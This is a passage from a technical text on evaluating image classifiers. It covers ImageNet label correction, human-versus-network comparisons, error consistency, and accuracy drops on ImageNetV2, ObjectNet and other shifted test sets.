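6. **Weight the sample.** Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 images are flagged and reviewers find 700 wrong labels among them. They also find 40 wrong labels in a random 800 of the other 8,000 images. Each sampled image stands for ten, so the estimated total is 700 + 400 = 1,100 wrong labels, or 11%. Now take a classifier that is right on 1,100 of the flagged images. On the unflagged ones it agrees with every label, so it is right on about 7,600, and its accuracy is about 87%. Without the random sample, the team would have reported 91%.
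7. **Look for patterns.** If several errors in the random sample come from the same class, review that whole class. These are likely to be systematic errors that all the classifiers have learned.
8. **Correct the key in both directions.** Remove wrong labels as well as adding missing ones. Publish the rules, the undecided images and each classifier's score under the old and new labels.

In the example, reviewers look at 2,800 images instead of 10,000, and the sampling adds a standard error of about 0.6 points to the estimate of the classifier's accuracy. A team that needs more precision can enlarge the random sample.

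## Comparing the classifier with people

Better test labels make a classifier's score more trustworthy, but they do not show how well people would do on the same images. The most widely quoted human result on ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from one person who labelled 1,500 test images in 2014.

### The 2014 comparison

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page to compare people with GoogLeNet, the network that won that year's competition. The page showed a test image beside a list of the 1,000 classes, with related classes next to each other and 13 training images as examples of each class. The annotator could scroll through the list or search it, and chose five classes, the same number of guesses as the network had.

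Untrained people found labelling the images very hard, mostly because they did not know which classes existed. The comparison therefore relied on two annotators who had practised on validation images. They averaged about one image a minute, but while they recognised some quickly, they spent several minutes on others, such as images of dog breeds and monkey species.

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
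|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The first annotator made fewer errors than the network, and the second made many more. Almost half of the second annotator's errors came from not considering the right class, and more practice would probably have reduced errors of this kind.

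The first annotator's lead over GoogLeNet is unlikely to be luck. The annotator alone was right on 72 of the 1,500 images, and GoogLeNet alone on 46. If the two were equally accurate, the annotator would lead by at least this much only about 1% of the time. But this calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of images, not in the choice of annotator, and the two annotators differed far more from each other than the first did from GoogLeNet.

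The annotator and the network also failed for different reasons. Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors by hand and estimated how many had each cause:

| Cause | GoogLeNet (102 errors) | First annotator (76 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Many objects, with no clear main one | 24 | 12 |
| Small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 0 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other abstract form | 6 | 0 |
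| Similar species or breeds | 7 | 28 |
| Did not think of the class | – | 18 |
| Too few example images | – | 4 |

A person can recognise a barely visible quill from the way someone holds it, but may not recognise a brown Kelpie if all 13 example Kelpies are black. There were only 30 images that both the person and the classifier got wrong, so always picking the better of their two answers would have given an error of 2%.

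Claims that networks had surpassed people on ImageNet appeared in early 2015, and the first annotator's 5.1% error rate became the usual human baseline. That figure is rough even for that one person, because a sample of 1,500 images leaves a margin of about one percentage point either way. If the second annotator had been the baseline, GoogLeNet would have surpassed "human level" in 2014.

### Five trained people in 2020

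A year-long experiment by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), reported in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, makes the 2015 claims look premature. They gave people more training and counted any valid answer as correct. They also allowed only one guess per image, because five guesses can make a hard distinction trivial. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, for example, so a classifier that recognises a turtle can name all five without telling them apart.

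Three of the researchers first reviewed all 182,597 different answers that 72 networks had given on 40,683 images, and marked each one right or wrong. About half of the images came from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNetV2. After a six-month break, the three and two colleagues used other validation images to train for the test. They practised on groups such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays, with immediate feedback, and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. A member of a local kennel club helped with the dogs.

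All five then labelled 2,000 images over 28 days, 1,000 from each set in mixed order. They could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. The median time was 26 seconds per image, but some took up to 40 minutes. Finally, the group reviewed the new answers mixed with answers from networks, and did not look up which were their own.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
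|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network (FixRes) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

The best network of 2020 beat two of the five people on the original images, but it beat none of them on the 590 classes of inanimate objects or on ImageNetV2. Each of the five people did about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original images, while the networks lost between 5 and 8 points. FixRes lost accuracy too, even though it had also trained on a billion images from Instagram. According to Shankar and colleagues, the five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of early 2015.

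Images of dogs account for much of the people's remaining error. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which show objects.

The people who took the test in this experiment also decided which answers were valid, a weakness that more training could not remove. Persons D and E had not seen the images beforehand and still beat the best network, although D's lead on the original set was only 0.2 points. But they had learned the classes with the others and helped to write the guide. If all five misunderstood a class in the same way, their mistake was treated as the correct answer.

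Networks have improved since then. Vasudevan and colleagues reported a score of 97.9% in 2022, slightly above Person E's, but they used a larger set of images and reviewed only the network's apparent mistakes.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared GPT-4o with trained annotators. They relabelled 625 ImageNet classes, then took images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. Annotators saw each image again beside the original label, the new label and the answers of two models, without knowing which was which. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, they replaced the label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it. A model's disagreement with careful human labels is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong, although the study looked only at disputed images, so the figure is not the annotators'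 overall error rate. The researchers concluded from their relabelling that people working with language models now produce the best labels at this scale.

### What agreement measures

Because human labels are the answer key, a more accurate classifier can lose to a less accurate person.

Suppose a test has ten classes and 1,000 images, and 90% of its labels are right. A classifier is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the labels' errors and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. It matches the label on 855 of the 900 correctly labelled images. On the 100 wrongly labelled ones, it matches only when it makes the same mistake, which has a probability of 0.05 × 1/9 for each image. Its score is

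0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 1/9 ≈ 85.6%.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and 10% of its labels are wrong. A person who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the label errors, scores about 81%. If the person instead repeats half of the labels' mistakes, 50 of their 100 errors match the label and the other 50 fall on correctly labelled images. They are also marked wrong on the 50 mislabelled images they get right, so they score 90%.

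| | True accuracy | Matches on 900 right labels | Matches on 100 wrong labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, independent errors | 95% | 855 | 0.6 | 85.6% |
| Person, independent errors | 90% | 810 | 1.1 | 81.1% |
| Person who repeats half the wrong labels | 90% | 850 | 50 | 90.0% |

The person in the last row scores more than four points higher than the classifier despite making twice as many mistakes. A classifier that made no mistakes would only tie with this person, because it would lose a point for each of the 100 wrong labels. People who share the annotators' background and read the same instructions could easily share some of their mistakes.

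The classifier can also have an advantage if it learned from the same flawed labels, as EVA-02 did. In the relabelling by Kisel and colleagues, EVA-02 was the most accurate of 13 models on all the images. On the 1,894 images that show a single class other than the original label, it ranked 12th, with 26.8% accuracy. The most accurate model on those images was InternVL3.5, a multimodal language model that ranked 11th overall.

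### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the truth

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) argue in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that people can show that a classifier is better than they are even when the test labels are unreliable, provided that several people have labelled each item. Their method finds an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the classifier's. If the classifier's lower bound is higher than the annotator's upper bound, the classifier is more accurate than the average annotator.

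The ceiling comes from how often annotators agree with each other. Two annotators who are both right must agree. If their correct answers are independent or tend to occur on the same items, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Their rate of agreement is therefore at least that product too, and averaging over all pairs gives

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement).

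If annotators agree on 81% of the items, for instance, the average annotator is right at most 90% of the time.

Strictly, the average must include each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. This raises the ceiling considerably when there are few annotators, so Xu and colleagues also use a version that leaves these pairs out. That version gives a tighter ceiling, but it can fall below the annotators' average accuracy. For example, if one annotator is always right on questions with two possible answers and another is right half the time, they agree half the time. This gives a ceiling of 71%, although their average accuracy is 75%. With many annotators, the two versions are almost the same.

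The method uses the classifier's rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label, usually the majority vote, as a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy. This assumes that when the majority is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the true class as to repeat the mistake. On all other images, agreeing with the majority is the same as being right.

In the example above, two people with independent errors and 90% accuracy agree 81.1% of the time, so the ceiling is about 90%. The classifier is right 95% of the time, but its floor is its score of 85.6%. The method cannot certify the classifier because this floor is below the ceiling. With more annotators, the majority vote might be right 99% of the time. The classifier would then agree with it about 94% of the time, which is above the ceiling, and would pass.

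The rates of agreement come from a finite sample, so both limits need a margin for sampling error. The probability that a measured rate is off by more than t in a given direction is at most exp(−2Nt²), where N is the number of items. If the ceiling is 90%, the floor is 92% and the pool of annotators is large, the method gives about 93% confidence with 10,000 items that the classifier is better than the average annotator. With 1,000 items it gives no guarantee.

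Xu and colleagues tested the method on generated pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, where the truth was known. Ten crowd workers named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 pictures. Both assumptions held. In the shape task, an annotator was right 54% of the time overall and 59% of the time when another annotator was also right. When the majority was wrong, the better of two networks gave the true shape 89.5% of the time. The method certified this network with more than four annotators for colour and more than six for shape.

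This was an easy test of the second assumption, because the networks had learned from generated examples and had little chance to pick up the annotators' mistakes. On real data, Xu and colleagues applied the method only to text. In a task with 10,000 sentence pairs, the average annotator's ceiling was 87.9% and the best model's floor was 91.9%, which gave a confidence above 99.9% that the model was better. In a five-class sentiment test, the ceiling was 66.0% and no model's floor exceeded 59.1%, so the models could have been better or worse than people.

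The method fails when the classifier has learned a systematic error. Suppose many annotators label the images in a two-way test. Each annotator is right 95% of the time on 900 ordinary images but only 10% of the time on 100 sidewinders, and their errors are otherwise independent.

- The average annotator is right on 865 of the 1,000 images, or 86.5%.
- Pairs of annotators agree on 89.65% of the images, so the ceiling is 94.7%.
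- The majority vote is right on the ordinary images and wrong on the sidewinders.
- A classifier is right on 860 ordinary images and calls every sidewinder a horned viper. It agrees with the majority on 960 images, so its floor is 96%.

The method would put the classifier at least 1.3 points ahead of the average annotator, but the classifier's true accuracy is 86%, half a point below the average annotator's. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions by getting true labels for a small sample, and they warn about annotators who collude. They also prefer more annotators than classes, which for ImageNet would mean over 1,000 people per image. Even a sound certificate compares the classifier only with the average annotator, who may be much less accurate than the best annotator or a panel.

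### Error consistency

A classifier and a person with the same accuracy may fail on different images, as GoogLeNet and the first annotator often did. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency. They note whether each of the two was right or wrong on every image, and count how often both were right or both were wrong. Two accurate observers will often both be right by chance, so the measure, written κ (kappa), subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

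κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 1 means that the classifier and the person fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. If their accuracies are p and q, the expected proportion of images that both get right or both get wrong by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The 2014 comparison provides a worked case. The first annotator and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 images and both wrong on 30, so the observed agreement is 1,382/1,500, or 0.921. Their accuracies were 0.949 and 0.932, which gives an expected agreement of 0.888. Therefore

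κ = (0.921 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) ≈ 0.30.

The annotator and the network were both right or both wrong on 92% of the images, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance. Wrong test labels also inflate κ, because when both give the correct answer for a mislabelled image, both count as wrong. If both were marked wrong on the roughly five images that the organisers found mislabelled, excluding those images lowers κ to about 0.26.

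The same comparison between the two annotators, on the 204 images that both labelled, gives a κ of about 0.23. This is no higher than the first annotator's κ with GoogLeNet, but the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on so few errors.

### People and networks on distorted images

Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to this comparison, since people and networks make few mistakes on them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore used data from an earlier experiment with altered images, which were line drawings, black silhouettes, or images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair. Sixteen networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. The researchers averaged each network's probabilities over the ImageNet classes in a category,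 so that all the breeds of dog, for instance, counted towards "dog".

People agreed fairly well with one another about which images were hard. Networks agreed with one another even more, although they were less accurate than people. But on the line drawings and the images with mixed shape and texture, κ between networks and people was close to zero. On the mixed images, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 competition, scored 0.08 with people, so eight years of progress on ImageNet had not made networks' mistakes more like people's. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with ResNet-50.

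Silhouettes were an exception, as networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors more like people's on them. Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can be. People were right on 75% of the silhouettes and networks on 54%, so κ between a person and a network cannot exceed 0.56, even if the network misclassifies every image that the person does. Some of the gap in κ between pairs of people and person-network pairs can therefore come from unequal accuracy.

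Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. It would be harder to infer a shared strategy from shared errors, because two systems can fail on the same images for different reasons.

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 90 people and 85,120 trials. It included newer network designs and networks trained on up to a billion images. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the distorted sets, at least when people saw each image only briefly. A substantial gap in error consistency remained, although it was often smaller for networks trained on ten to a thousand times as much data.

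Multimodal language models may have moved closer to people on other tasks. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared written descriptions of scenes. On one of its two sets of images, older models' descriptions were significantly worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones, while those by multimodal language models were similar to people's. Here too, human descriptions were the standard, so the comparison measures agreement with people, and a model could not score higher by mentioning a relevant object that people had left out.

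### What makes a comparison fair

These experiments gave people very different tasks. In *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test with distorted images, 19 students saw each image for longer than people in the experiment with the shortest viewing time, but not as long as those in the experiment with the longest. They also had some practice and a bonus for good results.

| Experiment | Time per image | Permitted answer |
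|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014 | About 1 minute on average | Five of 1,000 classes |
| Shankar and colleagues, 2020 | Median 26 seconds, up to 40 minutes | One of 1,000 classes |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2020 | 0.2 seconds | One of 16 categories |
| *LAION-C*, 2025 | 2.5 seconds, then 2 seconds to answer | One of 16 categories |

**Viewing time.** Showing people an image only briefly makes sense for comparing a network with the first stage of human vision, since most networks process an image in a single pass from input to output. It is a poor guide to whether a network could replace an annotator, because annotators can look for longer than a fifth of a second. People also spend longer on some images than on others. Shankar and colleagues looked separately at the roughly three-quarters of images on which the median person spent at most a minute. On those from the original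 set, the five people scored between 97.6% and 99.5%, and the best network scored 96.2%.

**Knowledge of the classes.** The networks had trained on more than a million labelled images, while the first annotator of 2014 had practised on 500. An annotator can see an object clearly and still mislabel it because they don't know ImageNet has a class for it. But people also have a lifetime of experience with objects, and a guide with 100 examples per class lets them look up what a network must have stored in its weights. Reducing the list to 16 familiar categories avoids the problem of unknown classes, but it also removes the distinctions between breeds and species, on which networks did comparatively well.

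**Permitted answers.** Changing how a model is allowed to answer can affect its score as much as switching to a new model. In one test, Kisel and colleagues gave multimodal models the full list of 1,000 class names. In another, they let the models answer freely and matched each answer to the closest class name. Against the original labels, GPT-4o scored 75.4% with the list and 70.9% with free answers, while LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model, scored 43.4% with the list and 62.0% with free answers. Tests with four options were easier than either, but accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points when Kisel and colleagues replaced random wrong options with easily confused classes. A person choosing from four options and a model choosing from 1,000 would be doing different tasks, even with the same images.

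Which conditions are fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A test of whether a classifier can take over a job should give people the time, training and reference material they have in that job, but there is good reason to restrict all three when comparing how people and networks process images.

### What a claim of beating people must state

A claim that a classifier beats people needs at least the following details:

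- how many people took the test, how they trained, and whether the comparison is with their average, the best of them or a panel;
- which images both sides classified, and whether they came from the same source as the classifier's training images;
- how long people could look, what they could consult, and which answers each side could give;
- who decided the correct answers, and whether the people or the classifier could have learned the same mistakes;
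- how large the difference is, with its uncertainty, both overall and for kinds of class on which the two sides differ.

In the main comparison from 2020, a network trained on a billion additional images gave one answer for each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images and scored 95.5%. Five researchers scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on the same images. They had trained for the task, had no strict time limit, could consult a guide and examples, and had helped decide which answers were correct. The network beat two of the five on these images, but none of them on 1,000 images from the newer set or on inanimate objects in either set.

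## Testing on images like those met in use

Every network that Shankar and colleagues tested was 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet's validation images, although both sets came from the same website and were collected by nearly the same procedure. The images a classifier receives in a clinic or a forest differ much more from its test images, so its accuracy there may be well below its test score.

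Researchers usually make a test set by shuffling a labelled collection and setting part of it aside. The test images then resemble the training images in every respect, including unintended ones. For example, if 100,000 photographs from 50 wildlife cameras in a forest are split at random, each camera supplies both training and test images, often of the same animal seconds apart in front of the same trees. A network that associates one clearing with deer will do well on this test but badly on images from a new camera. A larger test set from the same 50 cameras would give a more precise estimate of accuracy on those cameras, but not of accuracy on new ones.

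### Three kinds of change

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it later receives. The difference can be in the pictures themselves, in how common each class is, or in what annotators mean by a class.

The images a classifier receives change when a hospital buys a new scanner or someone points a wildlife camera at a different hillside. The label "fox" still means the same thing and foxes are as common as before, but the pixel values are different. Nobody can work out the effect on accuracy from the old test set, because it contains no such images.

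A change in how common the classes are is easier to handle. ImageNet has 50 validation images of every class, a balance that hardly any place of use will share. If the pictures within each class stay the same, the classifier's accuracy on each class also stays the same, and its overall accuracy becomes

π₁a₁ + π₂a₂ + … ,

where a₁ is its accuracy on the first class and π₁ is that class's share of the new images. But overall accuracy can hide what has changed for the user. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of diseased eyes and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If half the eyes in a test set are diseased, 95% of the flagged eyes are diseased. In a clinic where 2% are diseased, 10,000 eyes include 200 diseased ones, of which the classifier flags 190, and 9,800 healthy ones, of which it flags 490. Only 28% of the flagged eyes are now diseased, although the accuracy is 95% in both places.

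The meaning annotators give to a class can also change, as it did for ImageNet's "canoe". Annotators at two hospitals may separate mild from moderate disease differently, so a classifier trained on one hospital's labels loses accuracy at the other even if the photographs look the same. A team can detect this by having both groups label the same images and comparing their answers.

### Repeating ImageNet's procedure

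Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to keep all three constant. They took photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing website that supplied the original validation images, and considered only those uploaded in a similar period. At least ten crowd workers judged each candidate by ImageNet's yes-or-no procedure. Each grid of images shown to workers also contained at least six original validation images, so the team could measure selection frequencies for old and new images in the same way.

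For each class, Recht and colleagues estimated the distribution of the old images' selection frequencies and drew ten new images with a similar distribution. They then reviewed the images by hand and removed incorrect ones. The resulting 10,000 images are what researchers usually mean by ImageNetV2.

| Network | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
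| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues compare to losing about five years of progress. The networks' ranking hardly changed. PNASNet dropped from first place to third, and AlexNet stayed in 64th.

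Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 10,000 images the 95% margin of error is at most one point. Recht and colleagues think a difference between the images is a more likely cause than researchers' years of tuning networks on the validation set. If tuning were the cause, the later networks, which had benefited most from it, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have contributed equally to every network's drop.

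Recht and colleagues found further support for this when they drew two more versions of the test set from the same candidates, choosing images with higher selection frequencies. Compared with the original images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with an average selection frequency of 0.73, 3.2 points lower at 0.85, and 2.1 points higher at 0.93. The labels in all three versions had passed the same manual review. Stricter filtering of the candidates therefore raised average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks since AlexNet.

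Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the ranking survived, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

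Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²)).

A new test set that is harder on average but equally varied lowers the number inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier. The measured drops are nearly the same: the number fell by 0.31 for AlexNet, from 0.16 to −0.15, and by 0.36 for PNASNet, from 0.95 to 0.59. A drop of 0.33 lowers accuracy by 13 points at 50% but by only 4 or 5 points at 95%, which is why better networks lose fewer points.

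### Noise in the selection frequencies

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that Recht and colleagues had not matched the selection frequencies correctly, which may explain why the new images were harder. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. The best guess at the true frequency also depends on the pool the image came from.

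Suppose a pool contains only two kinds of image, with true frequencies of 0.5 and 0.9. The probability that exactly seven of ten workers select an image with true frequency s is

120 s⁷(1 − s)³,

which is 0.117 for s = 0.5 and 0.057 for s = 0.9. If each kind makes up half the pool, about 67% of the images with seven votes are of the 0.5 kind, and the average true frequency of the images with seven votes is

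0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.9 ≈ 0.63.

If nine tenths of the pool are of the 0.9 kind, only about 18% of the images with seven votes are of the 0.5 kind, and the average true score of the images with seven votes is 0.83. Two images from different pools can therefore have the same measured score of 0.7, even though one is probably much easier to recognise than the other.

Fresh search results resemble the first pool because they include many doubtful pictures, while ImageNet's validation images resemble the second because workers had already filtered them once. Matching the measured scores therefore pairs old images with new ones that are harder on average. Collecting more votes reduces the problem slowly. Even if 28 of 40 workers select an image, its expected true frequency is 0.52 in the first pool and 0.64 in the second.

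Engstrom and colleagues compare this to selecting fair coins to match trick coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that land heads each time, the kept coins match the trick coins perfectly on those flips. More flips would reveal the difference, but the original ones can't, because they were used to choose the coins.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes, with 40 workers per image. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original images and 73% for ImageNetV2. The new averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, so ImageNetV2 was 4.5 points below the original instead of 2 points above it. The new workers were better paid and had a record of reliable work, which may be why both figures rose. But the bias also appears in the votes that Recht and colleagues collected. When Engstrom and colleagues matched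 images using five of those votes and measured them with the rest, the five votes overstated the true selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

Next they estimated how accurate the networks would be on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true frequencies as the originals. The estimate depends on how one deals with the noise that remains in 40 votes:

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
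| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the images by the new votes | 5.7 points |
| Also extrapolate from the effect of leaving out one worker at a time | 4.6 points |
| Fit a statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points |

Later papers quote a remaining drop of 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5, after attributing 8.1 of the original 11.7 points to the difference in selection frequency. This estimate depends on the statistical model, but even the simplest reweighting removes half the drop. The rest could come from other changes in the images, from tuning, or from further noise, since some workers select more images than others regardless of content. The original images had also passed two groups of workers, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one.

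The correction weakens one of the arguments that networks have not overfit to the validation set. With the correction, each extra point of accuracy on the original images comes with 1.01 ± 0.09 extra points on the new ones, so better networks no longer clearly lose less accuracy on the new images. They do not lose more either, as they would if tuning had seriously inflated their original scores.

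### Images with several valid labels

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues propose a different explanation in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024). If more of the new images show several classes, a test that accepts one label per image will mark more correct answers as wrong. They compared 315 networks on both sets. Accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 when only one label was accepted, and 0 to 11 points lower when any valid label counted. For 78 of the networks, this second drop was less than one point.

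Anzaku and colleagues base their argument on the share of images with several labels, about 16% in the original set and 48% in ImageNetV2. But the two figures come from different annotation procedures. For the original images, they used labels from ReaL, whose workers judged an average of about seven candidate classes per image. For ImageNetV2, they used labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators could choose from 20 suggestions per image. People who see more suggestions are likely to accept more. Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators also saw 20 suggestions, found several classes in 33.3% of the original images, about twice the share in ReaL.

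If the ImageNetV2 labels accept more answers as correct, that alone removes part of the drop in accuracy. All the suggested labels for ImageNetV2 came from one network, EVA-02, so the labels may also favour networks that make similar predictions.

Shankar and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having the same people label both sets under the same rules. In samples of 1,000 images, they found more than one valid label in 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones. This 4.4-point difference could lower a network's accuracy by at most 4.4 points, and by that much only if the network were always right on images with one valid label and always wrong on the rest. The samples are small, so the true difference could be close to zero or as high as 8 points. When they accepted every valid label, the networks they tested still lost 5 to 8 points. Multiple labels therefore probably explain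 some of the drop, but less than Anzaku and colleagues suggest.

The effects of the two corrections cannot simply be added, because both may remove the same part of the drop. For example, a photograph with the named object in a corner is likely to receive fewer votes and to have several valid labels. Neither correction explains why the new images were harder for networks but not for the five people whom Shankar and colleagues tested.

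### Unusual views and new places

Some test sets differ from ImageNet on purpose, whereas ImageNetV2 was meant to match it. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes, and told them which way to turn each object, where to place it and what angle to photograph it from. A chair might lie on its back on a bed. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On these shared classes, networks trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet itself.

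ObjectNet's instructions separate objects from their usual surroundings, so it is a good test of whether a network depends on those surroundings. It does not estimate accuracy in a real home, where most chairs stand upright on the floor.

WILDS, a collection of datasets published in 2021, covers changes in data that arise in practice. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used three of these datasets, along with ImageNetV2 and several others, to study how a model's accuracy on images like those it was trained on relates to its accuracy on images that differ from them. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large networks, and tested each on both kinds of image.

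| Dataset | Task | What is new in the test | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,000 ImageNet classes | A repeat of the collection | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam | Animal species | Cameras in other places | 0.881 for networks first trained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the others |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour in a piece of tissue | Another hospital | No reliable line |

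An R² of 1 means that accuracy on the old images predicts accuracy on the new ones exactly, after both pass through the inverse of the normal curve Φ. Where the line fits well, networks that do better on old images also do better on new ones, although all of them may lose accuracy. In experiments on small images, changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. The standard theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It says only that the two accuracies differ by no more than a measure of the distance between the two collections, so almost any ranking of the networks is possible when that distance is large.

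For some changes in the images, accuracy before the change is only weakly related to accuracy after it. In Camelyon17, the test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images and that prepares and scans its tissue differently. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the old hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to about 95%. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy over ten training runs. Training on artificially altered copies of the images reduced the variation substantially but did not remove it. A score from the old hospitals is therefore little help in choosing a network for the new one. Adding random noise to small images also weakened the relationship, but adding fog did not.

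Even a very good fit between accuracy on two test sets predicts how classifiers will rank better than it predicts how accurate they will be. To know how far accuracy will fall at a new site, a team needs labelled images from that site or a very similar one.

### Models trained on web-scale data

A model trained on larger and more varied data can score higher on new test sets than other networks with the same accuracy on the original one. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP, trained on 400 million web images and their captions, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet's validation images, but CLIP scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2 and 72.3% on ObjectNet, while ResNet-101 scored 64.3% and 32.6%.

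Newer models of the same type have closed much of the gap on unusual views. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) reports about 85% on ImageNet, 80% on ImageNetV2 and 88% on ObjectNet for its largest model. The ObjectNet figure covers only 113 classes, so it doesn't mean ObjectNet has become easier than ImageNet. Accuracy still drops by about 5 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 despite the extra training data, as it did for FixRes, the best network of 2020.

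Volkov and colleagues tested recent models on ImageNet's own images but divided them by what makes them unusual. These results are for images that show a single class:

| Images | Number | EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet's labels | SigLIP 2, largest version | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31,448 | 88.8% | 89.7% | 77.9% |
| Toys, drawings and other imitations | 410 | 79.0% | 85.9% | 75.6% |
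| Objects identifiable only by reading text | 284 | 82.0% | 96.1% | 87.3% |

EfficientNetV2's accuracy is almost 10 points lower on imitations. GPT-5.4's is about 2 points lower, which could be chance, since the margin of error with 410 images is about 4 points either way. GPT-5.4 is more accurate than EfficientNetV2 on objects that can only be identified by reading the text on them, although it is 11 points behind overall. A shop sorting photographs of packaging would therefore choose the wrong model if it went by overall accuracy.

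An object's surroundings also affect how well models classify it. When Volkov and colleagues cut out every labelled object and tested the models on the cut-outs, EVA-02 fell from 91.4% to 58.0%, while Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. This is a severe test, because many of the cut-outs show small objects that were never the main subject of the photograph, but it also turned EVA-02's 16-point lead over Gemma 4 into a deficit of 1.7 points.

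### Retinal screening in Thailand and India

How well a system works in a clinic depends on the people who take the photographs and act on the results, as well as on its accuracy on a fixed set of images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a Google system at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, whose answers could take weeks. The new system could assess a photograph within minutes and had been about as accurate as specialists in earlier tests.

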